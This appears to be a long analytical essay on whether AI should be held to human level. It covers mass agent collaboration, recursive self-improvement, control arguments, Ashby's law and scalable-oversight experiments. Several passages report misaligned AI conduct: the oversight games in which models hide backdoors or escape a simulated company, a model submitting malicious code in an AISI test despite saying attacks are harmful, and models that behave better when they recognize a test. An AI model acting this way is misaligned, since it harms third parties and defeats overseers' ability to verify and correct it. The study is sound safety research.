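### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Large numbers of copies are useful only if they can combine their work. The clearest evidence that they can comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. The proof shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it,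 can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, some looking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a counterexample. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems, showed them this solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

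The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or 41 per second for each of 10,000 agents. The task-based conversion above equates this to between 70 and 700 person-years of work, done in under four days. OpenAI told reporters that the work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison, a software developer and blogger, calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

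The credit is in dispute. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had used several companies' models in a private collaboration to show that a fluid without viscosity can break down under an outside force. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the equations they studied as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster objects that OpenAI took up their approach, which hardly anyone else was pursuing, after hearing about their unpublished work. He also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts that the pair had put into the company's coding tool.

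OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the forced version of the easier problem, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. At first, OpenAI thought it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models, but could not rule this out. It has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

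Whoever deserves the credit, thousands of AIs can evidently work on one hard problem without getting hopelessly in one another's way. This makes Bostrom's collective superintelligence look practical. The result is weaker evidence about AIs held to human level, because the model was considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra and a single agent may already have been better than most mathematicians. People also chose the problem, moved the agents and decided which ideas to pass on. Buckmaster and Alpöge made substantial progress with two people and commercial tools, so such large numbers of agents may not always be necessary.

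### Would AI stay at human level?

A company whose AI matched its best researchers would have an obvious use for the copies, which is to build better AI. Good's intelligence explosion started from a machine that surpassed every human, but recursive self-improvement could start with ordinary researchers in large numbers:

1. AI becomes able to do much of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results.
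2. The company runs many copies, so it does more research than its human staff could.
3. The research produces more efficient software, which lets the same chips run more copies or train a more capable model.
4. The larger or more capable workforce does the next round of research faster.

Whether the process speeds up depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Suppose the company's chips stay the same, and its software's efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer, and the explosion gradually ends. The value of r is uncertain and could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. More chips would speed up the process, and the copies could earn the money to buy them.

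A limit on individual ability would forbid the more capable model in the third step, but the company could still use each improvement to run more copies. The company would also have a workforce that could break the limit whenever someone allowed it to.

Several things could slow the process, including competition for chips between AI researchers and their experiments. On the coding-agent estimate above, 10,000 copies would use about a two-thousandth of Abilene, so a few thousand would displace very few experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* therefore goes too far when it argues that a company should run no copies at all if experiments are the bottleneck and the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher. But adding millions would not help much if they all had to wait for results.

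Work that AI can't speed up sets another limit. If half of a research project is coding, infinitely fast coding only doubles the pace, as readers pointed out when discussing Kwa's 2026 analysis of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. Human review is part of the other half. According to OpenAI figures cited by the investor Tunguz, people had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

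### The evidence from 2026

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its estimate on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considered that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers used AI mostly as an assistant, and there were only a few signs that research done entirely by AI would soon play a bigger role.

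In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small, loosely worded survey. The employees' estimate is still compatible with the lower figure. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole company would move only twice as fast.

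METR's estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if AI soon takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Outsiders can't easily check this, since Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could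 still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The situation may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely for any help from AI. The October report is the better evidence because it contains measurements.

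These reports make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research in at least one leading company. They don't show that the process can run without people or that it will keep accelerating, so forecasters disagree about the timing. On November 13 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for the automation of all work was 2040. On either view, AI passes human level within a few decades unless someone intervenes.

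### Could law and mutual checks manage the copies?

Billions of human-level minds already share the planet, and some of them are brilliant and malicious. Societies cope because people watch one another, disagree, and fear punishment. A would-be dictator needs thousands of helpers, any of whom may refuse or expose the plan. A society of AIs, or one of AIs and humans, might keep its members in check in the same way.

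Copies of a model could keep one another in check only if they were independent enough to catch one another's faults. If one accountant in a thousand is a thief, the other 999 can catch the thief. But if a model has a hidden tendency to steal, all thousand copies probably have it, including the one that audits the accounts. Using models from several companies would help if the models didn't share the same flaws and couldn't easily cooperate.

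The law would also need a way to constrain these AIs. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives the example of a start-up founder who has AI agents do market research, design a product and write the pitch to investors. The agents might breach a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead the investors, but they are not legal persons, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for what they did on their own. Fines and prison sentences deter people because people have something to lose, but it's unclear what would deter an AI copy that its operator can delete and replace in seconds. Kolt also expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law, and if they did most of that work, people would be relying on AIs to keep other AIs in check.

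Finally, people would need to keep up with the copies and hold enough of the world's resources to enforce a decision. An agent that writes 35 tokens per second already runs at about four times the speed of human thought, while courts take months. However, operators can record everything a copy writes and withdraw every copy they host if they find a serious flaw. Human law has never had such powers over people, so the comparison with society partly favours AI. But it supports having a limited number of varied AIs that people monitor well, and offers little reassurance about millions of identical ones.

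### What else a limit would have to cover

A rule that held each AI to the level of an expert would therefore have to restrict their number as well. A cap on the compute used to run AI could do part of this, depending on how it was worded. Aguirre's example cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would allow a million copies, by Karnofsky's estimate of what each one needs. The Abilene site has 20 times that capacity. If the rule treated every copy as a separate system, copies could fill the whole site without any of them exceeding the cap. A regulator would have to add up all the copies that work together or answer to the same operator, and perhaps limit the total across a country.

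Speed should be counted along with the number of copies, because one AI running at ten times human speed can do as much work as ten at human speed, if the work can be divided among them. Speed also needs its own limit where reaction time matters, because a single very fast AI may do damage in a cyberattack or a financial market before anyone notices.

Neither restriction would achieve much if an AI could get around it by copying itself. Karnofsky points out that even if people kept human-level AIs to a tiny share of the world's computers, an AI could still multiply by breaking into enough servers or finding a human ally to rent some. Limits on the number of AIs would have to cover companies that rent out computing power, and would depend on the security of everyone else's machines. They would be especially hard to apply to open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6.

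AI research may be the hardest use of AI to restrict, since the leading companies already rely on AI for much of their code. Banning all such help would be a drastic change, while banning only fully autonomous research would leave most of today's acceleration in place. One possible compromise, suggested by Google DeepMind's 88% figure, is that regulators could require people to steer some minimum share of the work. But an engineer who approves changes without reading them would raise that share as much as one who understands them.

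## Can people keep control of an AI more capable than they are?

The main safety argument for a human-level limit does not assume that a superhuman AI would be hostile. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent much more capable than its overseers can predict what they will do and find actions they have not prepared for.
2. Nobody can yet verify the goals of such an agent, or reliably give it the goals that people intend.
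3. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and to keep people from stopping or changing it.
4. Some of the resulting mistakes would be irreversible.
5. People should therefore not build such an agent until they can verify its goals.

A limit would work by keeping the first premise false. Aguirre accepts that AI at the level of a human expert might be manageable.

Chess shows why the first premise is plausible. A beginner who plays a champion can't say which move will decide the game, but can safely predict that the champion will win. But overseers have advantages the beginner lacks. They own the computers, decide what the AI may see and do, and can test it thousands of times before it does anything important. A champion who starts without a queen and both rooks may well lose to a good club player. The premise is therefore true only when the difference in ability is large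 enough, and nobody knows how large that is.

For the second premise, Aguirre compares AI to an intelligent psychopath, who knows what others consider right and can behave accordingly without caring about it. Rewarding an AI for good behaviour may produce one that shares its developers' values or one that has only learned what they want to see, and the two behave alike in ordinary use. The third premise has a parallel in business, where a for-profit company may seek political influence and obscure evidence that its products are harmful, although nobody founded it to do either.

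Experts disagree most about the speed of progress and the fourth premise. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, and that people would get no second chance. LeCun expects developers to improve AI gradually and find countermeasures as problems appear. For example, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will become more capable and whether people could recover from failures. Across more than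 9,000 pairings of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction, the paper found that the differences were mainly about forecasts and causes, not values.

Yampolskiy's standard is very strict. Aeroplanes rarely crash despite their faults, because engineers add backups that stop one fault from causing a disaster. However, backups work better against random faults than against a capable agent, which might misbehave only when the backups are unlikely to work.

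### What counts as control

Whether people can keep control also depends on what control means. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of a superintelligence is unattainable. Complete control here means that people can fully predict its actions and that it never violates a safety requirement. Nobody has that much control over a dog or an employee either, so the conclusion could be correct without settling whether people can control a superintelligence in practice.

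Aguirre sets a less demanding standard for meaningful control in *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*. People must be able to understand the AI, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that even this is essentially unattainable for superintelligence, though formally verified systems, built with extreme care and expanded gradually, might make it possible.

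*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a country that decides how to feed itself and succeeds is in control of its food supply, even if no one directs every AI that helps deliver the food. It could lose that control without any AI taking over, if AI disrupted the supply badly enough. This definition is the most useful of the three for judging a limit on AI ability, because people want to control AI mostly for the sake of other goals.

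### The slow chief executive and the fern

Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of a large company where everyone else works at a hundred times normal speed. In one of the chief executive's working days, the staff do a hundred days of work, or about five months' worth. They could negotiate and sign a contract while the chief executive was at lunch. In a later version, the company runs fifty times faster than the chief executive, so a week for the chief executive is almost a year for everyone else.

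Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The slow chief executive may do all three well and still be too late. Shareholders are already in a similar position. Many look at a company once a year and know little about its daily business, but they usually get what they want from it because accountants, directors and courts watch the managers for them. These watchers work as fast as the managers do, though, so people would need fast AI to watch fast AI. People could also pause the AI while they caught up, which a chief executive can't do with staff, but a company that paused often might lose business to one that didn't.

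In a more extreme comparison, Aguirre likens a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two would differ too much in speed and range of action for the word "control" to apply.

The obvious objection is that a fern doesn't want anything from a car company and couldn't check what it got, whereas a person can ask for a hospital, see whether it has been built, and complain if it is faulty. Aguirre has another version that partly meets this objection. In it, you are an AI loyally committed to carrying out the will of your creator, a potted fern that has perhaps left you some detailed notes and can answer one question a week. This fern seems to have wishes and can communicate them, yet you would still have to make many decisions yourself. Since the AI doesn't betray anyone, this version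 raises a separate problem from the safety argument, which is how much people would still decide if they handed their affairs to an AI that meant well.

AI companies hope to close the gap in ability step by step, with each AI helping to align the next. Aguirre extends his fern analogy to this plan. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it, and the child writes instructions for a second-grader, with a note persuading that child to follow them. The second-grader does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will end up doing what the fern wants only as far as its chief executive, board and shareholders happen to care about children and ferns.

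Long chains of delegation sometimes work. Voters get a bridge built through politicians, officials, contractors and engineers, most of whom they never meet. This works because people at each step can check on the next, and because the voters can see the bridge. Whether a chain of AIs would work depends on how well each AI can check a more capable successor, and researchers have begun to measure this.

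### What Ashby's law proves

Aguirre supports the fern comparison with a result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Under the law of requisite variety, as Aguirre roughly paraphrases it, a control system must have as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has independent ways to vary. A superintelligence would have far more ways to vary than a person, so it seems to follow that no person could control one.

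Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, derived the law from a simple game. One player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The letter where they meet is the outcome:

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator that wants outcome *a* can always get it, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ it would have no good answer to 3, so over many games at least two different outcomes would occur. In general, if no outcome appears twice in the same column, a regulator with R responses to D disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. Ashby usually writes this with logarithms:

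V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

V is variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With 1,024 disturbances and 8 responses, at least 128 different outcomes will occur. This minimum follows from a theorem about how letters can fill a table, so no invention could refute it.

The condition that no outcome appears twice in a column is essential, and Aguirre's paraphrase omits it. In real situations many disturbances come to the same thing without any help from the regulator. A tortoise's shell reduces a great variety of bites and blows to almost nothing, and the tortoise doesn't need a separate reply to each. If each outcome can appear k times in a column, Ashby's limit becomes:

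V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)

If k is 128, the same 8 responses may be enough to hold 1,024 disturbances to a single outcome. In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Heylighen and Joslyn point out that the popular version of the law, which requires the controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general". Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

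An off switch takes advantage of this. If cutting the power would stop all of an AI's thousand possible plans, the operator needs only one response. The law doesn't settle whether the switch would work against a very capable AI.

People don't need to control everything an AI does. Ashby counts regulation as successful if the outcome falls anywhere within an acceptable range. A thermostat keeps a water bath between 36 and 37 degrees without controlling individual molecules, and a patient may be satisfied with any of a hundred treatments that cure the disease.

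Ashby also describes how a controller can use a regulator more capable than itself. If a regulator must obey someone and can produce whatever outcome they choose despite all disturbances, that person has complete control over the outcome. In one example, twenty men cannot keep two thousand rooms at the right temperature and humidity by adjusting the controls themselves, but they may succeed by maintaining air conditioners that do it for them. Ashby then asks whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. He therefore saw his theory as a reason to hope for something like a controllable superhuman machine, whereas Aguirre cites the law as evidence that such a machine is impossible.

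His hope depends on obedience. The twenty men can tell a good air conditioner from a bad one by checking the room's temperature. A superhuman AI that shared people's goals would add its abilities to theirs, but one with other goals would be a disturbance they had to regulate. People can't use Ashby's law to find out which kind they have, so it doesn't replace the second premise of the safety argument.

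The law does show how little people can supervise directly. Ashby says that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to only one man-power. His decisions still started a world war because millions of others carried them out. Ashby also shows that nobody can regulate more than they can take in. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person about 3,500 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Aguirre's claim is slightly weaker than the fern comparison suggests. He writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence only "approaches a mathematical fact", because the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

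### Can a weaker AI oversee a stronger one?

People cannot read everything a large group of AIs writes, so they might have an AI they trust read it for them. In an early experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones. The strong models often did better than their weak teachers, which suggested that flawed supervision could bring out abilities a model already had. The models are now long out of date, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the stronger model tries to deceive its supervisor.

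Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did test this, by instructing language models to play against each other. In each of four games, one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent it. The researchers gave every model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E₁ and its opponent's is E₂, the overseer's chance of winning is:

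p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A side has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated opponent, a 24% chance against one rated 200 points higher, and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher. At that difference, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

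| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right, without seeing the source material they used | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden flaw in a program that passes its ordinary tests | 10.0% |
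| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company over five simulated months | 9.4% |

Debate had the highest success rate of the four, but at this gap it was less than two percentage points better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Engels and colleagues found that larger gaps reduced success further.

The results are more encouraging about how oversight changes as AI improves. More capable models were better at judging debates, but they were no better at misleading judges when they were the debaters. Overseers also improved faster than their opponents at Mafia and Wargames. The attacker gained more only in Backdoor Code, mainly because more capable attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better. In the games actually played, even the strongest attackers did little better than 50% against the weakest auditors. The 10%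 estimate is therefore probably a projection for models more capable than those tested.

All four estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. Engels and colleagues call this arrangement nested scalable oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next, like the chain of schoolchildren in Aguirre's story. Smaller steps are easier, but every one must succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each have only a 73% chance of all succeeding. In simulations, several steps were often much better than one, but a single step was best when the game favoured the stronger side.

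The same reasoning applies over time. If p is the chance that oversight fails permanently for one generation of AI, and a new generation arrives every τ years, the time until people have only an even chance of still being in control is:

t = τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

If a new generation of AI arrives every year and each carries a 10% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% in less than seven years. A 1% risk would extend this to 69 years. The calculation assumes that the risk never changes, although people might learn from early successes or the AI might become harder to oversee. The irreversibility premise matters so much because a method that usually works is inadequate if people need it repeatedly and cannot recover from one failure.

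The games are weak evidence about real oversight. The models were playing roles, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out. The backdoors were often obvious to people. A real operator could also restrict an AI's access or have several overseers check the same work, and the games tested neither. So 9.4% is not the chance of containing a superintelligence. The experiments do show that an overseer's success depends heavily on the task, and that a weaker AI's makers trusting it does not make it a reliable overseer.

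### When checking is easier than doing

The strongest reply to the safety argument is that an overseer may not need to be as capable as whoever did the work. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, even one that took an expert an hour. If superhuman work is equally easy to check, people could use it without being able to do it themselves.

The best example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026, after finding it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, as thezvi quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean. One person reading ten lines a minute would need about 15 working years to finish it. On November 21, after several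 independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or steps it has already accepted. A proof with an error anywhere fails, no matter how persuasive or intelligent its author is. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions, but this takes far less work than finding the proof. Lean also illustrates the exception to the popular version of Ashby's law, because a proof can be wrong in endless ways and the checker needs only one response to all of them, which is to reject the proof.

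This works because mathematicians had agreed long before on exactly what would count as success. The proof also contains everything needed to judge whether it is valid, and nobody has to act on it before the check is complete. If Claude had produced a thousand false proofs first, rejecting them would have taken only computer time.

Most of the decisions that people might give to a superhuman AI are hard to check. Suppose a government asks one for a plan to reduce hospital waiting times. Voters disagree about how much to spend and which patients should come first, so there is no agreed definition of success to check the plan against. The plan's effects depend on how millions of people respond, and may take ten years to appear. Even then, the government can't observe what would have happened without the plan. Recorded waiting times might also fall because patients had given up trying to join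 the list. An official who checked only waiting times would approve a plan that had this effect. To check everything else, the official would need to understand the health service about as well as the AI did.

Many tasks fall between these two. Programmers can test whether software gives the right answers, but only for the cases they try. The flaws in the Backdoor Code game got through ordinary tests by design. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody understands how an AI designed it, though the trial may miss harm that takes twenty years to develop. In both cases, checking the work is easier than doing it, but slower or less complete than in mathematics.

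Debate between AIs is one attempt to simplify checking where there is no formal test. One AI recommends a policy, another looks for flaws, and a person only has to judge the arguments. The 51.7% figure is a poor result for this idea, at least in the simple form that Engels and colleagues tried. The better arguer can also convince the judge even when it is wrong, and the two AIs might cooperate instead of exposing each other.

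People could verify an AI's work perfectly and still not know whether the AI is trustworthy. The Lean proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it provides no information about Claude's goals. A system that only produces proofs may not need trustworthy goals, but one that also sends emails, spends money and runs other software takes many actions that nobody can verify.

### Evidence from 2026

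A cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 bears directly on the second premise. Anthropic's Mythos 5, running with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute says that no harm resulted. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replaying the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

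Aguirre's comparison with a psychopath describes this gap between knowing what people consider right and acting on it. The gap doesn't prove that the model has no concern for others, because people under pressure also do things they would condemn in a questionnaire. But it does mean that developers cannot verify a model's goals by asking about them. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment of the incident.

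LeCun could point out that people noticed this failure, studied it and suffered no harm from it. Newer Claude models also attacked less in the replays, as one would expect if developers learn from mistakes. However, these models more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test. The replays can't show whether the models would behave equally well when they were sure the situation was real, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

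METR assessed the risk more broadly in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It described Anthropic's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

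This judgment is the closest thing to direct support for a limit, since it means that the models were safe mainly because their abilities were already limited, though not by design. That protection disappears as the models improve, and METR's measurements suggest that Anthropic's are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. The next model won't necessarily be dangerous, because better alignment training or monitoring could replace that protection. But a developer whose new model is much more capable can't reuse the main reason for thinking the old one was safe. It has to show that its safeguards would work against a model able to test them, and METR did not find that Anthropic had shown this even for the weaker models of July.

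## If a superhuman AI meant well, what would people lose by letting it run their affairs?

Suppose developers solve every problem of control and build a superhuman AI that is wise, kind and almost never wrong. It runs the hospitals, the economy and most of the government, and people live longer and more comfortably than ever. The safety argument for limiting AI no longer applies, but some people would still want a limit. They might feel that they had nothing useful left to do, question the AI's right to govern them, or worry that they could never take their affairs back.

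### The Culture and the extra lion

The best-known picture of life under kind superhuman machines comes from Iain Banks's science-fiction novels about a society called the Culture. Enormous AIs called Minds run its ships and cities. Its citizens are healthy and beautiful, live for around four hundred years, don't need money, and have glands that release pleasant drugs on demand. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within except "the urge not to feel useless". Its people satisfy that urge by working to improve less advanced civilizations.

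*Amputation of Destiny*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), argues that this remedy can't work. The Minds could do the good works better and faster, so the humans who take part are only filling roles that somebody left open for them. Yudkowsky compares them to the four children in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, who are supposed to save Narnia from the White Witch, although the lion Aslan musters the army before they arrive and defeats the Witch himself. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense if the children did it alone. In his words, "this story has an extra lion", and the Culture has the same problem with its Minds.

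Yudkowsky then asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth, freedom and long life either with Minds around or without them. He expects that many people would prefer humans to stay the main characters, "with no higher beings above us". He takes this preference seriously because he thinks people have only their own preferences to build the future from. In the Culture, humans need to be needed, and the Minds don't need them. Yudkowsky thinks this could be solved either by keeping superintelligences out of the activities humans take part in, or by giving human-level minds different emotions so that they don't feel overshadowed.

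Yudkowsky refuses to create greater minds now, on his own authority, among billions of people who never agreed to it and could not undo it. He says he does not want to ban such minds for ever. He would let living people grow into them over time, and he thinks later generations might start out that way. He also believes the universe is large enough that it already contains minds far greater than his.

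The choice Yudkowsky offers leaves out what people would lose by giving up the Minds. An imaginary reader in his essay objects that you can't remove the Minds and keep what they provide, and Yudkowsky replies that this makes them a necessary evil. He hopes to get the benefits from a powerful optimizer that isn't a person, but such a machine could leave people with just as little to do. A parent whose child has leukaemia would probably accept being much less useful if it meant a cure.

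One reader of the essay argued that the Culture's humans do need the Minds, because every age has people who seek glory through conquest, and only something stronger can stop them. This is a good argument for some kind of guardian, but a weaker one for the Minds as Banks describes them, since stopping conquerors doesn't require running everything else.

Another reader thought that the wish to matter is really a wish for status. Only a few people in any community can be famous, so most would feel overshadowed even without the Minds. A third did not expect to be the main character in any future and saw no reason to care who was. A fourth pointed out that people call a plumber to fix a broken tap without worrying about becoming less self-reliant.

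These replies explain much of Yudkowsky's intuition, but not all of it. A nurse who sits up with a frightened patient is useful without outranking anyone or making other nurses less useful. If a machine could comfort the patient better, she would lose some of that usefulness, and the loss would have little to do with status.

### Worthwhile lives without useful work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what people would do in a "solved world", where machines do everything better than they can. Many hobbies would lose their point, as jobs would. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brain. Bostrom thinks much of value would remain. People could feel pleasure and have rich experiences, such as being absorbed in great music. They could do things for their own sake, and adopt goals to have something to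 strive for. A golfer who wants to finish a round in under eighty strokes can't hand this over to a machine, because the goal is to do it herself. People would also have ties to one another that machines could not replace. A grandmother who wants her grandchild to sing at her birthday would not want a better singer instead.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher accepts that with automation, much of what happens in the world would no longer depend on what people do. Machines might take over science and the fight against poverty as well as paid work. But he thinks people could flourish by playing games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined broadly as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A game can require real skill, courage and friendship even though its goal is arbitrary. Banks made a similar point in a later Culture novel, as one of Yudkowsky's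 readers recalled. A famous composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. It could, but it replies that people still climb mountains they could reach by helicopter.

Both books make a convincing case that a life without useful work could be good, but neither supplies what Yudkowsky thinks is missing. He acknowledges that the Culture has very complicated games but complains that nothing in them has lasting consequences. A doctor who loves medicine because it saves lives can't get the same satisfaction from a medical game, however difficult, and she would miss it even though the next generation might not.

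### Mathematicians after AI

Mathematics offers a small preview, because AI has overtaken people in parts of it within about a year. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. Of those who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay over the previous couple of months. Only 9% had become more likely to, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Aaj Tak's Hindi news report, *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, adds that 76.5% felt less motivated to work on hard problems because of AI, and that 59% worried about whether mathematics would still be an interesting and meaningful career in ten years.

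Some of the written answers resemble Yudkowsky's complaint. One mathematician wrote up several proofs that an AI discovered and thought the results were nice, but added, "I am not proud of them." Another would rather leave the field than do a "maximum AI" version of it. Accomplished mathematicians can feel this too. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT-5.6 Pro then solved at its first attempt. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes him as finding this "very strange and not particularly pleasant".

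The survey is weak evidence about life under a benevolent superintelligence. Brandenberger and colleagues distributed an online form through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so the most worried people may have been the most likely to answer, and they warn that it is not rigorous data collection. Almost everyone replied before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems. The bigger difficulty is that the answers don't separate worry about losing meaning from worry about losing income. Aaj Tak reports that 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, one that can lead to a permanent university post. People who fear unemployment have good reason to lose heart, even if they would happily do mathematics unpaid, but people in the Culture don't have to worry about rent.

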